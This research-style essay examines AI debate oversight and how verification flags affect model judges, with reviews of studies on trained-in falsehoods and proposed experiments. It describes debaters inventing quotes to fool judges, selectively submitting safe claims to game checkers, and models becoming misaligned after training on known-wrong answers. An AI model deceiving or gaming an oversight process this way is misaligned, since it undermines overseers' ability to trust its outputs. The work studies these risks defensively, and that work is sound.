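Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that asking a model about a false claim it was trained on can miss part of the damage. A developer who checks for a failed flag this way might therefore not see all of its effects. The false training text in the study carried no flags, so the study covers what happens after a model learns a falsehood, not whether a flag prevents that learning.

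Researchers trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matched copies on the true capitals. The models then played a game with eight city cards. A program asked seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was among four of the cities, then picked the card that best fitted the answers. The program's rule never changed, so different picks had to come from different answers.

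After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. But they led the program to pick it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthfully trained copies. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 1.1% to 2.8%. The program also picked other wrong cities, because a mixture of true and false answers often pointed to a third city. In Gemma-2-9B, picks of the false capital rose by about 10 points, while correct picks fell by 26 points, from 88.1% to 61.7%.

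The direct questions could also make a model look less damaged than it was. With half as many false statements, two small Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases covered 375 rounds of the game, 25 each. One model picked the false capital in 26 rounds where its truthfully trained copy had picked the true one, and the other did so in 12. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way in only 3 and 1.5 rounds on average, so the effect is small but probably real. In the model with 26 changed picks, the preference for the true capital had shrunk from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15, so it had barely passed the direct test.

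Slocum and colleagues found a similar split. A model trained to believe in a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair one model by training it on the true capitals. It ranked the true capital higher in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but only 10.8% of its picks in the game were correct, slightly worse than chance. A copy that had never learned the false capitals got 88.4% of its picks right after the same extra training.

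The model seems to have mostly lost the ability to answer the game's questions, although the result looks like a false belief that survived its correction. The program picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 rounds, and the model answered "true" about half the time whatever the correct answer was. The collapse also depended on the false statements replacing the true ones. When the two had appeared together, accuracy after correction was 82.7%, with no consistent difference from the copies that had only seen true statements.

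A second case used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police had arrested 183 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers to general prompts about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183. In a further test, models learned the false story from the phrase "arrests for arson" even when the posts gave the correct number, 24, so a check that searched only for the wrong number would have missed it.

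### Training judges and debaters

None of these experiments trained a model on debates, so applying their results to debate is an inference. The risk seems greatest if a developer fine-tunes a model on whole transcripts as ordinary text. The model would then learn to predict the invented quotes as well as the tags next to them. An unverified tag is also a weaker warning than the ones that failed in *Negation Neglect*, because it doesn't state that the claim is false.

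Other ways of training a judge are probably safer. If the transcript stays in the prompt and the loss covers only the verdict, the judge isn't trained to write the false quotes. Slocum and colleagues found that leaving the user's messages out of the loss reduced a model's belief in the false claims in its training conversations. Training on verdicts also rewards the judge for using the tags, if they help it reach the right answer.

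The amount of repetition also differs. Slocum and colleagues usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents about a claim before a model believed it, while a false quote in a debate might appear in only a few transcripts. A large set of debates would also show the judge the same tags on thousands of different claims, which could help it learn what the tags generally mean. The judge would be more likely to believe a popular falsehood if many debates repeated it.

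Debaters are a harder case because they write the false claims themselves. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of arguments that won, so if an invented quote fools the judge, training can reinforce it even though a program later marked it unverified. Training on flagged transcripts might also teach a model to invent quotes. Mayne and colleagues trained models on conversations labelled as examples of how an assistant should not behave, and at least one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, adopted the bad behaviour about as often as it did when trained without the label. They did not see this in every model.

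Arguing for answers it believes are wrong could also affect how a debater behaves outside the debate. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on wrong answers to harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more strongly the model disbelieved these answers, the more often its later answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning they showed harmful or deceptive tendencies. When the training questions were about mathematics, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on mildly wrong answers to more than 60% after training on the most absurd ones. The model still gave the true answers a higher probability in multiple-choice tests, so it had learned to say things it didn't believe.

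During training, a debater's prompt tells it which side to argue, whereas Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained their model to give false answers without any such instruction. This difference could matter a great deal, because Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that a model learns less of an unwanted behaviour if its training prompts ask for it. An instruction to argue for the wrong answer might protect a debater in the same way.

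The online essay *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* raises the puzzle of why an instruction should work when a warning fails. Possibly, both let the model learn the exact material it trains on but limit how far that material affects other behaviour. If so, a debater told to argue for a falsehood might stay honest in other tasks and still get better at inventing quotes in debates.

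## How are flags likely to work in a debate, and how could that be tested?

Only one experiment on AI debate, the tag-swapping test, changed the flags in finished transcripts, and it measured only the judge's accuracy. Predictions about flags in debate are therefore inferences from how news readers, jurors and language models behave in other tasks. The probabilities for the six predictions here are rough judgments.

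### What judges will probably do

A flag will almost certainly (about 95%) lower belief in the flagged claim, as long as the judge knows what the flag means. Warning labels lowered belief in false headlines by about a quarter on average. The model judge in the tag-swapping test followed the tags under strict instructions but ignored them under looser ones, so the condition matters. The prediction would be wrong if a large experiment found that a flag from a reliable checker lowered belief by less than 5 points out of 100.

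A flagged claim will probably also keep influencing the judge more than the checker's error rate justifies. Readers of the warehouse story went on blaming paint and gas after the retraction, and most of the open language models that Ding tested leaned towards facts that the prompt had corrected. But an opponent in a debate can offer another account of the same events, and doing so removed most of the false inferences in the warehouse experiments. A frontier model may also be able to discount the old claim by reasoning about it. The prediction is about 75% likely to hold for people and 60% for current models. It fails if the judgments of those who saw the flagged claim are as close to the judgments of those who never saw it as Bayes' rule requires, given the checker's error rate.

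The effect on untagged claims should depend on who made them. Headlines in a news feed come from many outlets, so a warning on one is little evidence about the next. In a debate, the same debater wrote the flagged claim and the sentences around it. If the checker marks only failures, belief in the opponent's untagged claims should rise a little, as in the implied truth effect, while belief in the flagged debater's other claims should fall. Human judges have ruled strongly against debaters they caught in an obvious lie. This prediction is less certain (60%) because the implied truth effect is small and general suspicion could cancel it. A rise in belief in the flagged debater's other claims, or a fall in belief in the opponent's, would refute it.

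Verified tags on true but irrelevant claims will probably pull weak judges towards the debater who made those claims (65%). There is little direct evidence for this, because a bug in the checker undermined the examples in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*. A better reason to expect it is that a judge who merely counts verified quotes would pass every test of tags so far. Strong judges should be much less vulnerable. An experimenter could test the prediction by adding and removing the verified tag on a claim that both sides accept and that fits either answer. If weak judges' verdicts stayed the same, that would refute it.

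Wrong flags should reduce weak judges' accuracy more than strong judges' (65%). A strong judge can notice that a flag doesn't fit the rest of the evidence, while some small models adopted almost any answer that a group agreed on. The gap may vanish when only the checker can see the source text, because even a strong judge then has little to compare the flag with. If weak and strong judges lost equal accuracy in debates with other evidence, that would count against the prediction. Before anyone relies on a critic, Elasky and colleagues propose auditing whether it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge will check its claims. The same audit would suit a checker.

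### Debaters who choose their own checks

Fact-checkers choose which news claims to check, but in a debate the debaters may choose. The program in the story debates checked only the quotes that a debater submitted, and in the COVID-19 debates by Rahman and colleagues, the debaters decided which evidence to mark. A debater who wants to win will submit claims that are sure to pass, so a judge who knows this can learn something from the claims that the debater did not submit.

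Economists worked out this logic for sellers and buyers. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can't lie but can be vague. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer assumes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If the label is blank, the buyer assumes the box is empty. A seller with even one apple therefore does better by saying so, and every seller ends up revealing the exact number. Economists call this unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misreport them, when buyers can tell that he is hiding something.

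Applied to flags, let $\pi$ be the judge's initial belief in a claim, $a$ the share of true claims that the debater submits and $b$ the share of false ones. If the checker makes no mistakes and tags everything it receives, then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{untagged}) = \frac{\pi(1-a)}{\pi(1-a) + (1-\pi)(1-b)}$$

Suppose a debater makes 100 claims, 50 of them true, and submits 80% of the true ones and none of the false ones for verification. The judge then sees 40 verified claims and 60 untagged ones. Of those 60, 10 are true, so the probability the judge assigns to an untagged claim being true should fall from 0.5 to about 0.17.

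On a news feed, by contrast, a missing mark should raise belief in a claim, from 0.5 to 0.63 in the earlier example with 50% coverage. Judges who don't know who chose the claims can't tell whether a missing mark should raise or lower their belief.

The logic weakens when checks are scarce. Suppose a debater makes ten claims, five of them true, and can submit only two for checking. If the debater submits two true ones, three of the eight untagged claims are also true, so belief in an untagged claim should fall only from 0.5 to 0.38. Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. If the salesman shows two test scores, a 9 and an 8, the buyer infers that the others are 8 or lower, so the product may still be good.

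Disclosure costs can have a similar effect. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces this point to work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s: if disclosure is expensive, people with mildly good news keep quiet along with those who have bad news. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure can survive as long as nobody would have to pay more than the disclosure is worth. In a debate, the main constraint on disclosure is usually space. A debater with 250 characters for quotes may leave out a genuine passage to make room for a better one.

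A debater may also not know which claims would pass. Dye showed in 1985 that silence is ambiguous if the sender might be uninformed. A language model quoting from memory may be unsure whether it has every word right. In the example with 100 claims, if it recognises only half of its true claims as safe and submits all of those, 25 of the 75 untagged claims are true, and belief in an untagged claim should fall to 0.33.

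Finally, the judge has to draw the inference. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed good information and withheld bad, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback.

Language models seem to have the same weakness. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had one model describe a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another model. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts. The receiver could check only half of them, with a limit of between two and eight checks, and then had to guess all the facts. In the games with 24 facts, the five models tested left out between 50% and 77% of the facts as senders, weighted by importance. As receivers, the same models barely lowered their guesses for facts that were left out. On a scale where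 zero means guessing the average value for a missing fact and a positive score means guessing lower, they scored between -0.02 and 0.10.

We can't say exactly how much lower the receivers should have guessed, because senders faced a small penalty for each claim and so had reasons other than deception to leave facts out. Mahmud and colleagues also reran the game with one pair of models and let the receiver see the true value of every fact the sender mentioned. The sender nearly stopped inventing facts and instead left out the unfavourable ones. The receiver's guesses were still more accurate than in the ordinary game, so checking helped overall despite these omissions.

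### Does an opponent solve the problem?

That game had no opponent. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise a result by Milgrom and Roberts that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one sender wants it known. Debate seems to meet this condition, because one side always benefits from the right answer. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition isn't generally enough for an unsophisticated judge, but that strongly opposed interests can partly make up for the lack of sophistication.

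In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) showed that when senders hold different evidence and disclosing it is costly, adding a second sender can make the first disclose less, even if the two want opposite outcomes. Suppose a debater's evidence would raise the judge's belief that the debater's answer is right from 0.4 to 0.6, and submitting it costs the debater as much as a 0.15 rise in that belief is worth. A lone debater would submit the evidence, because the gain of 0.2 exceeds the cost. But if the debater expects an opponent's evidence to raise the judge's belief to 0.5 anyway, the gain shrinks to 0.1 and the debater stays silent. When both sides reason this way, the judge can end up worse informed than with one debater.

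The result reverses if senders are penalized for hiding evidence rather than for disclosing it. Kartik and colleagues found that each sender then discloses more when the other does. The rules of a debate should therefore penalize holding back an important claim, but not submitting one. For example, the opponent could name a claim, and a refusal to submit it would count as a failed check.

The sixth prediction is that debaters who choose which of their claims are checked will submit safe ones and leave the most important doubtful ones untagged, and that judges won't be skeptical enough of the untagged ones (75%). The prediction fails if judges are as skeptical of untagged claims as they should be, given what the debaters have chosen to submit.

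Even perfect checking leaves a debater some freedom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses a mathematical model in which a debater slants each report too slightly to affect who wins. The slants can still give the judge information about some other matter, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper's partial remedy is to look for a slant that persists across several rounds, which a checker examining one claim at a time would miss.

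### Four ways to design the flags

If true, false and unchecked claims each had their own mark, the judge wouldn't have to guess what a blank or an "unverified" tag means. In the experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect on sharing, but they also made people warier of unstamped headlines, so honest debaters could lose credit for claims that nobody checked. Confirming true claims is trivial for a program that matches quotes but a lot of work for a checker that assesses truth. If debaters choose which claims to submit for checking, "not submitted by the debater" would be a better label than "unchecked", because the judge should treat the choice not to submit a claim as weak evidence against it.

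A flag could also include a reason and the correct fact. The judge would then have something to put in place of the false claim, and in the warehouse experiments such a replacement worked much better than a bare retraction. The reason would also show the judge when a quote was flagged only because one word was miscopied. But reading an explanation takes attention, and a written explanation can make the checker's mistakes more persuasive, so it is safer to show only the relevant passage from the source.

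Deleting a false claim before the judge reads it should work best against lingering influence. The judge can't reason from a claim it never saw, whereas Ding's experiments suggest that a false claim can still influence a language model after it is corrected. But the judge then can't correct the checker's mistakes. In the debate about Dan and Blote, deletion would have removed the barred door, which was the best evidence for the right answer. Deletion also hides that a debater made something up, unless a note in the transcript records the deletion.

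The checker could instead pick claims at random, so that debaters can't influence which ones it checks. If it also marks both passes and failures, a missing mark is no evidence about whether a claim is true. Random checks can deter lies too, but only with heavy penalties. Suppose the checker examines two of a debater's ten claims, and a lie that escapes raises the chance of winning by 10 points. The lie escapes 80% of the time, so the penalty for getting caught must lower that chance by more than 40 points to deter lying. Random selection also wastes checks on unimportant claims. If the answer depends on only two of the ten claims, two random checks will miss both of them 62% of the time.

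Quotes take very little effort to check, so the best design is probably to check all of them, use separate marks, and show the source passage beside quotes that almost match it. For claims that take a lot of work to check, it makes sense to let the opponent choose most of the checks and to pick a few at random. The opponent has a reason to choose claims that matter, and the random checks cover falsehoods the opponent missed. Deleting flagged claims is worth the risk only if the checker almost never rejects a true one.

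### A decisive experiment

The experiment should use finished debates, so that the versions judges read differ only in their flags. In each transcript, the researchers would pick one quote that matters to the answer. Half of these quotes should be genuine and half invented, with some of each on both sides of the debate. The researchers would then randomly assign each judge to one version of the transcript.

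| Version | What the judge sees | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | The quote without a mark | The quote's full influence |
| Correct flag | A mark that matches the facts | The benefit of a good check |
| Wrong flag | The opposite mark | The harm from a checker's mistake |
| Deletion | The transcript without the quote | The verdict without the quote's influence |

Earlier debate experiments lacked the deletion version, so they couldn't show how much a quote still influenced judges after it was flagged. The debaters should write their arguments without seeing each other's, as in Radhakrishnan's debates, because otherwise an opponent might respond to a quote that has been deleted. Every judge should get the same instructions, with no advice to distrust untagged quotes.

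Judges also need to know how often the checker is wrong. If half the flags were wrong, a sensible judge would ignore them. The researchers could make 30% of the flags wrong, tell the judges so, and measure whether they changed their judgments by the right amount as well as in the right direction.

Each judge would first give a probability for each answer to the debated question, and then answer questions about particular claims, which might otherwise prompt the judge to reconsider. These questions would cover the quote itself, something that follows from it (such as whether the machine passed through a barred door), and two untagged claims, one from each debater. A model judge can answer each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that no answer affects another.

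The number of judges depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose accuracy is 76% without a flag, as it was for model judges in the debates by Khan and colleagues, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 81% at the usual 5% significance level. Each version then needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.76 \times 0.24 + 0.81 \times 0.19)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}050$$

independent judgments. The tag-swapping test used 150 questions, about a seventh as many. If 30% of flags are wrong, 1,050 wrong flags require 2,450 correct ones, and the whole experiment needs about 5,600 judgments.

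Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. If 20 people judge the same transcript and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, their verdicts provide only about as much information as four independent ones. Running one model 20 times on one transcript provides even less. The debates from *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* are public and would do for a pilot, but they cover only 106 questions, and the larger judge got 98% of them right without any checks, so it has almost no room to improve.

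Two changes would make the experiment smaller. The first is to have a model read the same transcript with and without the flag, in separate conversations, and count the verdicts that change. If the flag corrects 10% of verdicts and turns 5% from right to wrong, about 470 transcripts are enough to detect the gain. People can't forget a debate they have just read, so each person would read only one version. The second change is to ask them for probabilities, which carry more information than choices. Suppose the quote moves the average probability from 0.40 to 0.67, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.3. About 480 people per version would then be enough to detect that a fifth of the quote's influence remained after the flag.

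Fixed transcripts can't test the sixth prediction, because the debaters have already finished writing. Testing it requires live debates, each randomly assigned one of three rules: the debater picks the claims to check, the opponent picks them, or they are drawn at random. The debaters should know the rule before they start and play enough rounds to adapt to it, since a model that has never faced a checker may not yet have learned what to hide.
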